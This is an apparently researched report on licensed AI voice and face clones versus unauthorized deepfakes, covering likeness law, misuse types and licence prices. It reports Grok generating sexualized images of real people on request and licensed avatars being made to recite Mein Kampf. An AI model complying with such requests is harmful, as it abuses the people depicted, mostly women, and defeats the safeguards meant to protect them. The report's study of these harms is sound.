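Without licensed avatars, some of the misuse might have happened to other people. In Fortune (2024), a Synthesia executive described the case of Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian student with a YouTube channel about wellness. Someone fed her videos into a cloning platform to portray her as a Russian woman looking for a Chinese husband. The executive had a commercial interest in criticizing less strict competitors, but the case does show that scammers can operate without licensed avatars. If the supplement seller would otherwise have cloned a stranger, misusing Jacqmein's avatar did not add to the total amount of misuse.

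Propagandists are the hardest customers to screen or punish. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1091* records that videos supporting Burkina Faso's junta, which appeared to use Synthesia avatars, began circulating in January 2023. Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup* (2023) reported that it was unclear who had made them.

### Losing control of one's own identity

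Rothman supports people's right to control their likenesses but objects to letting anyone else own that right, which happens when a person transfers it to a company instead of licensing the company to use the likeness. She asked Congress to imagine that Taylor Swift's first record label, Big Machine, had acquired permanent rights to her voice and likeness. The label could release new songs in her cloned voice and send a hologram of her on tour. If Swift recorded her own songs, the label could sue her for violating the right to her own identity.

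In Rothman's view, two draft bills then before Congress would have allowed this. One allowed transfers only by people who were over 18 or had a lawyer, but she argued that young athletes and actors would still have too little bargaining power. She compared selling one's identity to selling a vote or an organ, which the law forbids at any price. Because a very broad licence can have the same effect as a transfer, she also wanted licences to cover only specific uses and to leave people in control of what their replicas say and do.

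A transferable right would also make it harder to measure unauthorized imitation. If Big Machine held Swift's rights, it could release 100 cloned songs that she hated, and none would count as unauthorized. Measured unauthorized imitation could then fall even as people lost some control over their likenesses.

Bryan Lourd and others want to extend the principles of copyright to likenesses. Rothman criticizes that approach in *Copyrighting People* (2025). US copyright exists mainly to encourage people to create works, and copyright owners can sell their rights freely. Rothman argues that people don't need an incentive to have a face or a voice, and that they could lose control of their likenesses if those rights can be freely sold. A replica may itself qualify for copyright. The visual effects company Metaphysic has applied to register its founder's digital replica and presents registration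 as a way for its clients to protect themselves. Rothman warns that copyright can also give a replica's owner a means of controlling and silencing the person it depicts.

Congress has since met some of her objections. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act prohibited transfers during a person's lifetime. But Rothman warned in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* (2025) that the bill would "legitimize deceptive uses" of replicas. It let representatives license a person's replica without that person's knowledge, and she feared that courts might accept a description of the intended use as vague as "in audio-visual works". The 2026 version, now before Congress, requires a living adult's own signature. A licence for a minor needs a court's approval, lasts at most five years and ends when the minor turns 18. A headline on Rothman's website, Rothman's Roadmap to the Right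 of Publicity, calls the revised bill "mostly improved".

If a licence or contract covers the use of a replica, the bill would impose liability only if the parties signed it after the bill became law. The bill would therefore not apply to the voice-assistant actor's perpetual contract. It also leaves courts to decide how much detail a licence must give about the intended uses.

### Licences for the dead

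An estate can license a replica of someone who died before generative AI existed. ElevenLabs offers the voices of Mark Twain and Thomas Edison, who died in 1910 and 1931. Edison objected to at least some uses of his identity, since Rothman notes that he won a lawsuit over a quack medicine that carried his name, likeness and signature. But no one can ask him whether he would have licensed a clone of his voice. Heirs may know what someone who died more recently wanted, but they also receive the licensing income.

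The bill before the U.S. Congress would give heirs an exclusive right over replicas of a person for ten years after the person's death. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent public use of the person's voice or likeness. The right would also cover people who had already died, though not Twain or Edison, who died more than 70 years ago.

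Rothman criticized a similar arrangement in the 2025 version because it gave longer protection to families who commercialized their dead relatives than to families who did not. She also pointed out that the tax authorities would treat the right as part of the estate. A family might then have to sell licences to pay the tax, even if the dead person had opposed licensing. The 2026 text lets heirs renew without licensing a clone if a film or recording is still on sale, because that counts as public use. This helps the heirs of film stars more than the heirs of people who left no such work to sell.

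Services that recreate the dead often publish little about who gave permission. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined the public documents of 93 services, including memorial chatbots, static memorials, pet memorials and general cloning tools. For 82 of them, the documents contained little information about consent or authority, or about how to object. They did not open accounts or test the services, so some may have safeguards that they don't advertise. Most of the 93 also have nothing to do with celebrity estates.

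One of the study's four detailed cases is closer to the legitimation argument. A third party made videos of Qiao Renliang, a dead Chinese celebrity, which circulated publicly until his family objected. If licensed revivals of dead stars make the practice seem respectable, more videos like these should follow. But nothing in the Qiao case suggests that a licensed revival inspired the videos.

### Clones in place of paid work

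Rothman also warned Congress that a lucrative market in dead stars' likenesses would take work from living performers. Clones of living performers could do the same. *ElevenLabs risks alienating voice actors and unions*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes a licensed voice as an asset that can substitute for future recording sessions. Actors told Sharma and colleagues that clients use AI for "pick-ups", small corrections that they would once have rehired the actor to record, and one reported losing minor roles to AI-generated voices.

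Some licensed avatars replace very little paid work. TikTok promoted its avatars to small businesses that may lack the time and money to hire actors. Moore's company had sometimes paid people $20 to $50 to record a video, so he didn't think the avatars were necessarily taking money from performers.

In all these examples the buyer would otherwise have hired a person or made no advertisement. The displacement rate for such sales is close to zero, so selling more of them would do almost nothing to reduce unauthorized copying, though they don't increase it either. A voice actor who loses a job to a licensed clone has a real grievance, but nobody has been copied without permission. Celebrities may be different, because a buyer who wants Michael Caine's voice in particular can't get it from another actor and is more tempted to clone it illicitly.

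### Better terms and older tools

Defenders of licensing reply that better terms can prevent most of these harms. One such term is a right to withdraw, which ElevenLabs gives people who put their voices in its library. Withdrawal can stop new recordings once the notice period ends, but it doesn't erase advertisements that buyers have already downloaded.

Contracts can also restrict what buyers do with a clone, and SAG-AFTRA advises performers to have a clear contract before they grant rights to their name, image or voice. But restrictions work only if somebody enforces them. Synthesia said it had introduced new procedures since the Burkina Faso videos, but an AFP journalist made an avatar on another platform say outrageous things. CNN got some of TikTok's avatars to recite parts of *Mein Kampf*. TikTok replied that a few users had reached an internal test version and that it would have rejected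 the videos if anyone had tried to post them.

Script approval gives performers the most protection. The five people in the table could have refused all of those uses if they had read the scripts first. But approval takes time, which makes copying without a licence more attractive. In the earlier advertiser example, if script approval doubled the cost of delay to 4,000, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 23.8%, rather than 19.8%, for the licence to be the better choice. For a TikTok advertiser who spends $20 on a campaign, waiting for an actor to read the script could cost more than the advertisement. A marketplace that protects its performers well may therefore draw fewer customers away from unlicensed copying.

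Defenders also point out that cloning tools spread before the marketplaces did. The voice actor Bev Standing sued TikTok in 2021 for using her voice in its text-to-speech feature without permission, three years before the company introduced its licensed avatars. Hobbyists had been downloading models of real people since at least November 2022. Rothman traces unauthorized use back to cases like Abigail Roberson's, who found her face on 25,000 flour advertisements in 1900.

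Licensing can't have caused copying that came before it, though it may have encouraged some of the copying that came later. Closing the marketplaces would stop the sale of licensed clones, but hobbyists and scammers would still have the free tools and model files they already use.

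## What unauthorized imitations are made for

A third view is that licensing hardly affects the most harmful imitations, because nobody would license their voice or face for theft, humiliation or deception. Marketplace companies see an unauthorized copy as a missed sale, while scholars of sexual deepfakes see it as abuse. Cha, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *My Body is Not Your Porn*, trace South Korea's deepfake scandals back through extortion rings and hidden-camera videos to a long-standing hostility towards women. If they are right about the cause, making permission easier to get would change very little.

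A licence can replace an unauthorized copy only if the person copied would agree to that use and the copier would pay for it. If a tenth of unauthorized copies met both conditions, licences could replace at most that tenth. Licensing could still reduce the rest by making punishment more likely, but it could also increase it by making imitation seem normal.

### Commercial copies

Commercial copying comes closest to meeting both conditions. The voice actor Gayanne Potter alleges that the Scottish rail company ScotRail used her voice without proper consent in AI-generated train announcements. A rail company has money, a reputation to protect and an ordinary need for a voice, so a licensed voice could serve it just as well.

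Potter's case appears in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, a catalogue of voice-cloning risks by Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), two of whom had earlier interviewed voice actors about cloning. They gathered 569 incidents from four databases of AI incidents and consumer complaints, 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports collected directly from 187 people. They labelled the risks in each item and grouped similar ones, producing 82 risks in six broad groups. One group covers labour and commercial rights, and its risks appeared only among voice actors and celebrities. The other five cover privacy and safety, security breaches, false information, platform failures, and psychological harm.

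The catalogue sorts risks without estimating how common or serious they are, so one group in six doesn't mean one incident in six. The victim counts from Sharma and colleagues are more informative. Their 569 incidents included 235 victims among the general public, 150 among high-profile people such as politicians, 112 celebrities and 61 voice actors. Companies pay for the voices of celebrities and voice actors, but the people who imitated most of the other victims probably wouldn't have wanted to buy a licence.

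Some businesses that imitate people without permission could easily have asked for it. One actor reported that a game company cloned her voice to add corrected lines instead of hiring her again. The company already knew how to reach her, so difficulty getting permission can't explain the copying. If it wanted to avoid paying her fee, a cheaper licence or a credible threat of a lawsuit might have stopped it, but a more convenient marketplace would not have.

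Other copies only look commercial. Scammers made AI videos of several women who post online and used them to promote false or offensive products. None of the women would knowingly have licensed that. If the scammers had licensed a stock avatar like Simon Lee's instead, there would have been fewer unauthorized copies, but the harm would have shifted to the person whose likeness the avatar uses.

### Pictures of celebrities

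The best evidence on what people want from copied faces comes from Civitai, a website where hobbyists share image models and can offer a small reward to whoever best fulfils a request. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 were for images of real people or for models that could produce them. Of the 323, 289 targeted women and 24 were explicit.

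They first sorted the requests by Civitai's ratings of the example pictures that members attached. A request counted as explicit if any of its pictures was rated R or higher, a range that starts with partial nudity and graphic violence. For the remaining 2,752 requests, they used the language model GPT-4.1 to assign each one a main theme based on its title, description and pictures. They chose GPT-4.1 because it agreed with a human annotator more often than an alternative model did on 150 test requests. The theme for requests involving a real person took priority over all others. GPT-4.1 assigned it to 315 requests, and the annotator rejected 16 that did not target a real person, leaving 299.

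GPT-4.1 classified the explicit requests from their titles and descriptions alone, because GPT models refuse to process highly explicit pictures. It flagged 31 as requests for real people, and the annotator kept 24.

This procedure probably undercounts explicit requests for real people. It would have missed a request whose pictures showed a recognizable actress but whose text didn't mention her. It also counted a request with mild pictures as non-explicit even if the text asked for something more explicit. But a few of the 323 requests may not have been unauthorized. Three members said they wanted a replica of themselves and a fourth said the pictures showed their wife, though nobody could check these claims.

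Of the 323 requests, 299 were not explicit, and the number of these that a licence could have replaced might be close to zero or close to 299. The range is this wide because Ghosh and colleagues could not observe why people made the requests or how they used the results. Actors were by far the largest group of targets, and some actors do license their likenesses. A student filmmaker might have paid for a licence if one had been available, but a fan who wanted a desktop background would not have.

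Several details suggest that it was low. Civitai's notice on most requests for real people allowed only non-commercial use, so anyone who obeyed it was not making an advertisement. Rewards for non-explicit requests of all kinds averaged $5.30, although some members also paid extra outside the system. That is about what the fan in the earlier example would pay for a birthday clip, and too little to justify the effort of getting a licence. Most requests were for LoRAs, which are files that can be used to generate any number of pictures. An actor who licenses one advertising campaign would not normally hand over such a file.

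Women were also the targets of 266 of the 299 non-explicit requests, whereas advertisers and studios hire many men. Admiration or sexual interest would explain this imbalance better than commercial demand would.

The almost 35,000 free models that Hawkins and colleagues counted were also on Civitai and show a similar pattern. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women. Forty-six of the 100 depicted people in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. Uploaders received about $1,500 in tips for all the models, or roughly one cent per hundred downloads. Because the models were free, the tips don't show the most that downloaders would have paid, but they give little sign that many would buy from a legal seller.

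A small number of enthusiasts supply many of the models. One account had uploaded 975, and it seems unlikely that someone who just needed a particular actor for a project would upload that many. Almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Requests were also concentrated, though less sharply. The most active fifth of the people requesting real individuals posted about 56% of those requests, compared with 53% for non-explicit requests in general and 49% for explicit ones. Even if these frequent requesters were willing to pay, they would need licences from many different people.

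Labels are weak evidence of how people use the models. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide that a model was meant for making them. A model advertised with modest pictures can produce explicit ones when someone runs it on their own computer.

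Civitai also applied its rules unevenly. Its notice about real people, which included a rule allowing only work-safe images, appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests but only 58.3% of the explicit ones. Requests for real people continued after the site banned them in August 2024. A member who saw others make such requests without a warning had little reason to think permission was necessary.

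Fan work can also do harm that a licence would not have prevented. Sharma and colleagues describe a video in which an AI imitation of the voice actor Erica Lindbeck sang as one of her video-game characters. The video came down at her request, but the dispute set off so much online harassment that she deleted her Twitter account. She had not wanted the song made, and its maker might not have paid for a licence anyway.

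### Sexual images

Most people would not license a sexual image of themselves at any price. In the scandals that broke in South Korea in 2024, members of Telegram groups made and shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. Cha and colleagues report victims, including pupils and teachers, at more than 500 schools. No licence for such images of a child could be lawful, and where the aim is to humiliate an adult, her consent would defeat the purpose.

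People who are not public figures are targeted elsewhere too. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok, a chatbot that edits pictures in public replies on the social network X, had produced an image. Using an AI model and human annotators, the study found that in about 3% of the conversations, or roughly 1,500, somebody had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied.

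In these conversations, 25.1% of the targets were content creators, 23.9% were celebrities and 22.7% were private individuals. About 81% of targets appeared to be women. Unlike celebrities, whose agents can refuse a request, private individuals have no licensing business for an imitator to approach. The imitator needs only a photograph that is already on the platform.

Adult performers are a partial exception, because some might license sexual replicas of themselves. They made up 14 of the 100 most downloaded subjects on Civitai, with about 184,000 downloads between them. A paid replica might attract some of the people who downloaded these models, but it would have to compete with free models of the same performers.

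Licensed replicas would also have to compete with invented people. Only about 1% of the explicit requests on Civitai asked for a real person, although the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Most people seeking explicit images there were apparently satisfied with an invented person. Those who asked for a real woman presumably wanted that particular woman, so a licensed replica of someone else would be a poor substitute.

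### Fraud and political deception

Fraud meets neither condition. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a scam that depended on a mother recognizing her own child, so a stranger's voice from a marketplace would not have worked. The daughter would not have agreed to license her voice for this, and a licence would have left a record of the buyer.

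Price does not keep such people out of the licensed market. High-quality deepfakes sell on underground markets for $300 to $20,000 a minute, according to a report by the security company Kaspersky that Sharma and colleagues cite. At the top price, one minute costs twenty times what the actor Adam Coy received for a year's licence.

Official fraud figures are large but are a poor measure of cloning. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints of internet crime that involved AI, with losses of $893 million. These cases accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The AI label covers cloning but also chatbots that write messages and fake profiles.

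Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Some use fake videos of celebrities or chief executives, but many use AI to carry on thousands of written conversations at once. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, the category most closely tied to voice cloning, in which a caller imitates a relative or friend in trouble. The real losses are probably higher, since the FBI notes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved.

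People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. This total includes losses to anyone who pretends to be a bank, a business or a government office, with or without AI. In an alert, the FTC (2026) attributes a 40% rise in reports of government imposters partly to fake messages about unpaid road tolls, which require no cloned voice. The amount people lose to cloned voices and faces is therefore unknown, but a licensing market would recover almost none of it.

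Political deception is just as hard to replace with licensed imitation. Before Argentina's national elections, manipulated audio on social media made the footballer Lionel Messi appear to endorse the presidential candidate Javier Milei. Messi could have sold Milei's campaign a real endorsement, but the people who faked one wanted support he had not given. Someone also impersonated the Ukrainian diplomat Dmytro Kuleba on a live video call with Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The caller wanted to mislead Cardin, which would have failed if the caller had disclosed the replica.

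Politicians can license clones of their own voices, for instance to record campaign messages in several languages. This would save them recording time, but it would not replace the fakes their opponents make.

### Why nobody knows the shares

The evidence supports the third view for fraud, political deception and nearly all sexual imagery of real people. But we don't know whether these make up most harmful imitation, because no source measures each kind's share of all imitation. Even estimates of sexual imagery vary greatly depending on what researchers count and when.

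| Source | What they counted | Share that was sexual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Paid requests for real people, October 2023 to January 2025 | 7% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models of real people with the tag "sexy", up to December 2024 | 14.5% |
| Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* | Images that Grok posted in early January 2026 | At least 41% |
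| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Images that Grok posted from December 29, 2025 to January 8, 2026 | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Conversations in which Grok made an image, February and March 2026 | 3% |

The last three rows concern Grok. Conger and colleagues, reporters at The New York Times, used AI models to look for sexualized images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and also included men and children. Its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, with or without consent. On December 31, Elon Musk, whose company owns X, shared a picture of himself in a bikini, which would have counted under this definition. Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition that required somebody to ask for a sexualized image of a real person.

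X had also changed its rules before they collected their data. In January it restricted Grok's image-making on the platform to paying users, then said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. A study from early January would suggest that sexual images dominate Grok's output, and one from March that they are a small minority, but we could learn little from either about copying elsewhere.

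Each source also tends to collect different kinds of cases. Fraud victims complain to the FBI, but an actor whose voice is used in an advertisement is more likely to call a lawyer or a union. Only 63 of the FBI's AI-related complaints concern copyright, other intellectual property or counterfeit goods, and that count can't be a fair measure of unlicensed commercial cloning. The direct reports that Sharma and colleagues collected lean toward commercial cloning, since 96 of the 187 participants were voice actors. Some of those reports also describe misuse that participants feared or suspected.

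If most unauthorized imitations turned out to be harmless fan portraits, licensing could reduce the total number of imitations more than it reduces fraud and sexual abuse, but only if many of the people making those portraits would pay for a license.

To work out what share of unauthorized imitations is made for each purpose, researchers would need a sample that covered phone calls, private chats and home computers as well as public websites. They would also need to know what each imitation was for, which often only its maker knows.

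## What licences cost, what they pay and what an unlicensed clone costs

Even buyers willing to pay for a licence will compare it with a clone made without permission. The cheapest licences cover the voices and faces of unknown people, but buyers who don't need a particular person can often use an invented voice or face instead. Famous people have no close substitute, and licences for their likenesses rarely have a public price and can take weeks to arrange.

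### Selling an ordinary voice

A voice actor who wants to sell her voice on ElevenLabs' Voice Library needs a $22-a-month plan to make a professional clone. After uploading the voice, she can move to a cheaper plan and keep earning from it. According to ElevenLabs' *Payouts*, she should upload about two hours of clean recordings and then pass the company's voice check.

Next she chooses which uses to permit and how much notice she must give before withdrawing the voice, from none to two years. She can also turn on moderation that blocks sensitive content. The notice period determines her default rate of pay. A shorter one presumably pays less, since the company describes the choice as a balance between earning potential and personal preference.

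ElevenLabs staff check the voice for slurs, hate speech, risks to children and references to celebrities before it goes on sale, so the Library should not contain voices advertised as imitations of famous people.

The actor earns money for each character of text that a customer turns into speech with her voice, unless the customer has a free account. In 2025 ElevenLabs gave the default rate as about 3 cents per 1,000 characters, although sellers can ask for a different rate. At 3 cents, a ten-minute video script of 9,000 characters earns her 27 cents. ElevenLabs pays sellers every six to eight days, but in most countries only after they have earned $10. At the default rate, she reaches $10 after customers have generated about 56,000 words, if a word takes up six characters on average, including the space.

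Customers who already use the voice can continue until the notice period ends. An actor who chose two years' notice and withdrew in January 2027 would have to let them use it until January 2029.

### What sellers earn

ElevenLabs began paying voice owners one February and had paid them more than $1 million before the end of that year, according to its *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts*. The total had reached $11 million by November 2025 and was over $22 million six months later, with more than 10,400 people earning from their voices. That averages about $2,115 each since the scheme began. The $11 million paid in the last six months averages about $1,058 each, or $176 a month. At the default rate, earning that much would take roughly 14 novels a month read in the owner's voice.

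These averages are rough because ElevenLabs rounds its totals and gives the number of earners only at the end of the period. Many of them probably joined during the six months and had less time to earn. If the number had grown steadily from 5,200 to 10,400, for example, the average would have been $235 a month for each person selling at the time. But the count appears to leave out people who listed a voice and earned nothing, so the average for everyone who tried is lower.

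Earnings also vary widely between sellers, which the averages don't show. ElevenLabs profiles Simon Patrick, an audiobook producer who makes a full-time living from his voice, and his daughter Abby, whose voice earned enough for her to quit her day job and write novels. Jessica Anne Bogart, who has voiced characters in well-known animated series, earned more from the Library than from the previous five years of her acting career. If 1% of sellers had received half of the last $11 million, those 104 people would have made about $53,000 each in six months, and everyone else would have averaged $89 a month. ElevenLabs gives no median, so we can't tell how close this is to the actual split.

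### Whose work a Library voice replaces

Most buyers in the Library don't know whose voice they are using. Patrick sells his as "Christopher" and his daughter sells hers as "Amelia". Brad Barlow, the Idaho radio host, has 20 voices on sale, each with its own persona and backstory. Bogart says she did not want to "hide behind an alias", and ElevenLabs describes her as the first professional actor to join under her real name. An author who picks Christopher probably wants a British man to read a book, rather than Simon Patrick in particular. If Christopher were unavailable, the author could choose another narrator or a wholly synthetic voice, or leave the book unrecorded, but would be unlikely to clone a famous actor instead.

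The company's comparison of audiobook costs, under $100 in credits against $3,000 or more, supports the same conclusion. Patrick could not afford conventional recordings of his daughter's novels, and an author with a bigger budget might use the Library to save the narrator's fee. A licence would not have prevented an unauthorized clone in either case.

The $3,000 is one producer's figure, and part of it would have gone on studio time and editing. Even so, the owner of a voice receives far less from each book than a hired narrator would. A 70,000-word novel has about 420,000 characters, which earns the owner $12.60 at the default rate if the author generates each line once. The owner would need about 240 such novels to earn $3,000. But not every sale takes work away from a human performer. Some of Bogart's customers drafted a project with her clone and then hired her to record it in person.

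The Library has a better chance of preventing unauthorized copies when a company wants a certain type of voice and could copy an unknown actor from old recordings it has. Hutiri and colleagues describe companies that did this, and ScotRail's announcements are a similar case if Gayanne Potter's account is right. ElevenLabs includes a commercial licence with every Library voice at no extra charge, so a company that already pays for generated speech saves little by cloning somebody without permission. But a game studio that wants to correct a line in an existing character's voice can't use someone else's, however cheap it is.

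### Famous voices by request

ElevenLabs sells famous voices separately, through the Iconic Marketplace, which opened in November 2025. It had 28 voices at launch, including those of Liza Minnelli and Alan Turing, according to Holguin's *ElevenLabs launches a new "Iconic Marketplace" for licensing AI generated celebrity voices*. To add more, ElevenLabs announced a partnership with CMG Worldwide, which manages the estates of dead celebrities.

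By December 2026 the marketplace had grown to 39 voices, according to ElevenLabs' Japanese page for it, *有名人の声による、公式ライセンス取得済みのテキスト読み上げ*. Thirteen of them were fictional characters owned by the toy company Hasbro, such as Optimus Prime and Mr. Potato Head. The other 26 were real people, most of them dead, and no longer included Minnelli, Turing or Mark Twain. If the original 28 were all real people, the choice of real voices has shrunk slightly. Anyone who wants a current film star or singer will probably not find one.

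The page shows no prices either. Rights holders judge each request on the project's content, the person's schedule and how well the project fits the person's image. They then agree on the permitted uses, territory and duration in a separate contract with the buyer. ElevenLabs says that some requests move quickly, but that those involving a very famous person or a complicated use can take several weeks or more. Independent creators can apply as well as companies, but they must start this process before they learn whether they can afford the voice.

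The company's announcement of its deal with Michael Caine also gives no fee. Even if the fees were public, they might not show everything a celebrity gains. Matthew McConaughey both uses ElevenLabs and invests in it, and Jamie Foxx and Eva Longoria joined a funding round that valued the company at $11 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026).

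Caine's voice is also available in the ElevenReader app, which reads books and other texts aloud. Somebody who might have cloned Caine to read a favourite novel can hear his licensed voice there without asking for approval. The app does not help a person who wants Caine in an advertisement or a comedy video.

### Faces for microdramas

The clearest public prices for faces come from China, where producers increasingly use AI to make microdramas (series of very short episodes for mobile phones). Tang (2026) reports in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* that a 60-episode series costs 500,000 to 600,000 yuan with live actors but as little as 200,000 yuan with AI. Dai Zongqi, an actress who had gone weeks without work, was offered 500 yuan (about $74) for a year's use of her face. An unknown person usually gets 500 to 1,500 yuan for each project, and a minor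 actor or influencer gets 3,000 to 5,000. Producers can also buy 50 faces at once for 10,000 yuan, or 200 yuan each, with permanent rights to use them in a single drama.

Several online platforms now sell faces to these producers. Reporters from the Beijing newspaper 新京报 posed as buyers and sellers on three of them for *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026) and found faces priced from 50 to 10,000 yuan, mostly in the hundreds. On one platform, New Claw, a producer puts a face in a basket and pays, but the person has to confirm the sale before the pictures become available. The price depends on the use, so a face that costs 6,000 yuan for one purpose may cost 10,000 for permanent use in a drama or game.

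These are asking prices, and popularity doesn't explain them well. On another platform, one person with 464,000 social media followers asked for 500 yuan, while another with 154,000 asked for 2,000. All three platforms claimed to have completed projects or to have some under way, but the reporters found few publicly available finished works and could not confirm how many faces had sold.

Figures from ActID, a platform in Shenzhen, suggest that few had. ActID gave them to the news site Rest of World, and The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces* repeats them. About 300 people had agreed to license their faces through ActID, and two productions had licensed roughly ten of them. At 99 to 500 yuan an episode, a licence for a 60-episode series would cost 5,940 to 30,000 yuan. That is 3% to 15% of a 200,000-yuan budget, and much more than Tang's usual fee for a whole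 project.

Sales had not clearly improved by October. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) cites a report in Southern Metropolis Daily that many people on several platforms had received no money. Wang Jinlin, a model who joined ActID in May, had not had any requests. Producers had plenty of work in which they could have used these faces, as they released 430,000 microdramas in the first eight months of 2026, more than 90% of them made with AI.

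The platforms present a licensed face as a safe alternative to a stolen one, and thefts do happen. In March a blogger who wears traditional Chinese clothing found that somebody had used his photographs to create the villain of an AI microdrama. But a producer who needs a villain can generate one with an image model instead, and one director told Rest of World that most AI microdramas use entirely synthetic faces. *Rent your face for AI dramas* (Li, 2026) describes how the production company Sanxing gets distinctive characters by generating faces repeatedly and adding small imperfections. A producer who stops stealing faces can therefore stay within the law without buying a licence, which would leave the displacement rate low even if theft declined.

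Some people register for protection as much as for income. Wang hopes that ActID will flag unauthorized uses of her portrait, which would help her even if she never made a sale.

American producers have said little about what they pay to license a face. TheWrap's *Inside the Dark Underbelly of the Microdrama Phenomenon* reports that live actors in US microdramas earn at least $250 a day without a union contract, while leads negotiate $1,200. For comparison, the actor Adam Coy sold an avatar company a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000.

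A producer may also try to get a star's look without paying the star. Ofir Lobel, head of content at the AI microdrama company Shortical, said the company could have Brad Pitt "or somebody who looks like Brad Pitt", according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real — and Thriving Under Our Noses*. A company representative later said Shortical did not plan to use an actor's likeness without permission.

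### Stars and athletes

A production executive told the state broadcaster CCTV that buyers in China mostly want celebrities and popular microdrama performers. Licences for their likenesses cost far more. In July 2026 Joey Wang, who retired from acting in 2004, licensed her appearance in her twenties and thirties to a video game made by NetEase. Neither side disclosed the fee, but according to Tang, Chinese media later put the three-year deal at a seven-figure sum. If the sum is in yuan, it is at least 2,000 times what Dai was offered for one year.

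Fees for other stars are harder to find. AsiaOne's *Lawrence Ng sells image rights to AI film, gets paid without acting* (2026) reports that the Hong Kong actor, 62, sold a production company the right to recreate him at 20 for a film. The Brazilian footballer Neymar licensed his likeness for 16 AI microdramas on the platform FlareFlow. Broadcast's *Brazilian star will lead 16 scripted series that use AI production techniques* describes this as probably the first deal of its kind by a major sports star. FlareFlow timed the first six series for the 2026 World Cup, so it was paying partly for publicity that an unlicensed clone could not have brought.

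Another footballer, Cristian Volpato of Australia, has tried a quicker way to sell his likeness. He licensed a "digital twin" covering his appearance, voice, movements and performance data to Callandor, a Los Angeles company. Blake (2026), in *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights*, explains that Volpato sets his permissions in advance and brands check their plans against them, so they don't have to negotiate each campaign separately. In return, he gives up some control over individual deals. The arrangement could make a known person almost as easy to license as an unknown voice in the Library, but Blake reports no fee and no finished campaign. The article and its summary also give different dates for the deal, so the article is weak evidence even of the basic facts.

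The table gives the main published prices and the source of each.

| Licence | Reported price | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Library voice, owner's default rate | About $0.03 per 1,000 characters | ElevenLabs, 2025 |
| Voice on the Iconic Marketplace | Negotiated, none shown | ElevenLabs |
| Unknown face, one Chinese drama | 500–1,500 yuan ($74–$220) | Tang |
| Face on ActID, one episode | 99–500 yuan ($15–$74) | ActID to Rest of World, repeated by The Next Web |
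| Ordinary face, one short video | About 100 yuan ($15) | CCTV, repeated by Sixth Tone and Li |
| Joey Wang's younger face, three years | Seven figures | Unnamed media, repeated by Tang |

### The price of doing without permission

An unlicensed clone costs very little. PYMNTS cites the World Economic Forum's estimate that anyone can make a convincing video deepfake in 45 minutes with free software. Civitai no longer allows models of real people, but hobbyists who downloaded them for free before the ban can still run them at home. Commercial voice cloning is cheap too. ElevenLabs' $22 plan covers its most demanding kind of clone, so an amateur who settles for an instant one has little reason to spend more. The exception is high-quality deepfakes made to order on underground markets, which start at about $300 a minute.

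A microdrama producer who needs an ordinary face saves little by using one without a licence. Hongguo, the dominant Chinese platform for these series, guarantees about 100,000 yuan for each AI project in one of its programmes. If a producer could lose that payment for using a stolen face, a 500-yuan licence would be worth buying once the risk exceeded 0.5%, although an invented face would still be cheaper.

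The same producer could not afford a star. Joey Wang's reported fee, again assuming it was in yuan, is at least five times the budget of a cheap AI drama. A greater risk of punishment might persuade the producer not to copy her, but the producer still could not afford the licence and would have to invent a character or hire somebody less famous.

A national advertiser may already spend far more on air time than a famous voice would cost, and its lawyers and insurers will want to see a signed release. A free clone is therefore a realistic alternative to a licence only if the risk of getting caught is very low. Delay could matter more than price, because an advertiser with a campaign due next week can't wait several weeks for an estate's decision.

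Licences cost too much for many small creators. Someone who expects a comedy video with Caine's voice to earn $200 won't buy a $500 licence, even if punishment for copying him is certain. To sell to this creator, rights holders would have to charge much less and respond much faster, and they have little reason to spend time on such a small request.

Fans want to pay even less, and licences are out of their reach even though they could afford the cost of generating the speech. A 200-character birthday greeting would earn a Library voice less than a cent. A star who charged a hundred times the default rate would receive 60 cents, well below the $5 that the fan in the earlier example would pay. But an agent's time to read even one greeting would cost more than 60 cents, so the star could make such sales only by letting software approve them automatically.

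## What union agreements require of studios and advertisers

Many performers who sell the use of their face or voice for a few hundred dollars negotiate alone. SAG-AFTRA, the US screen actors' union, represents about 160,000 performers and media professionals, and its contracts set minimum pay for digital replicas and rules for getting consent. The contracts bind only the employers that have signed them. These employers include the major film studios, several of the largest game companies and many national advertisers.

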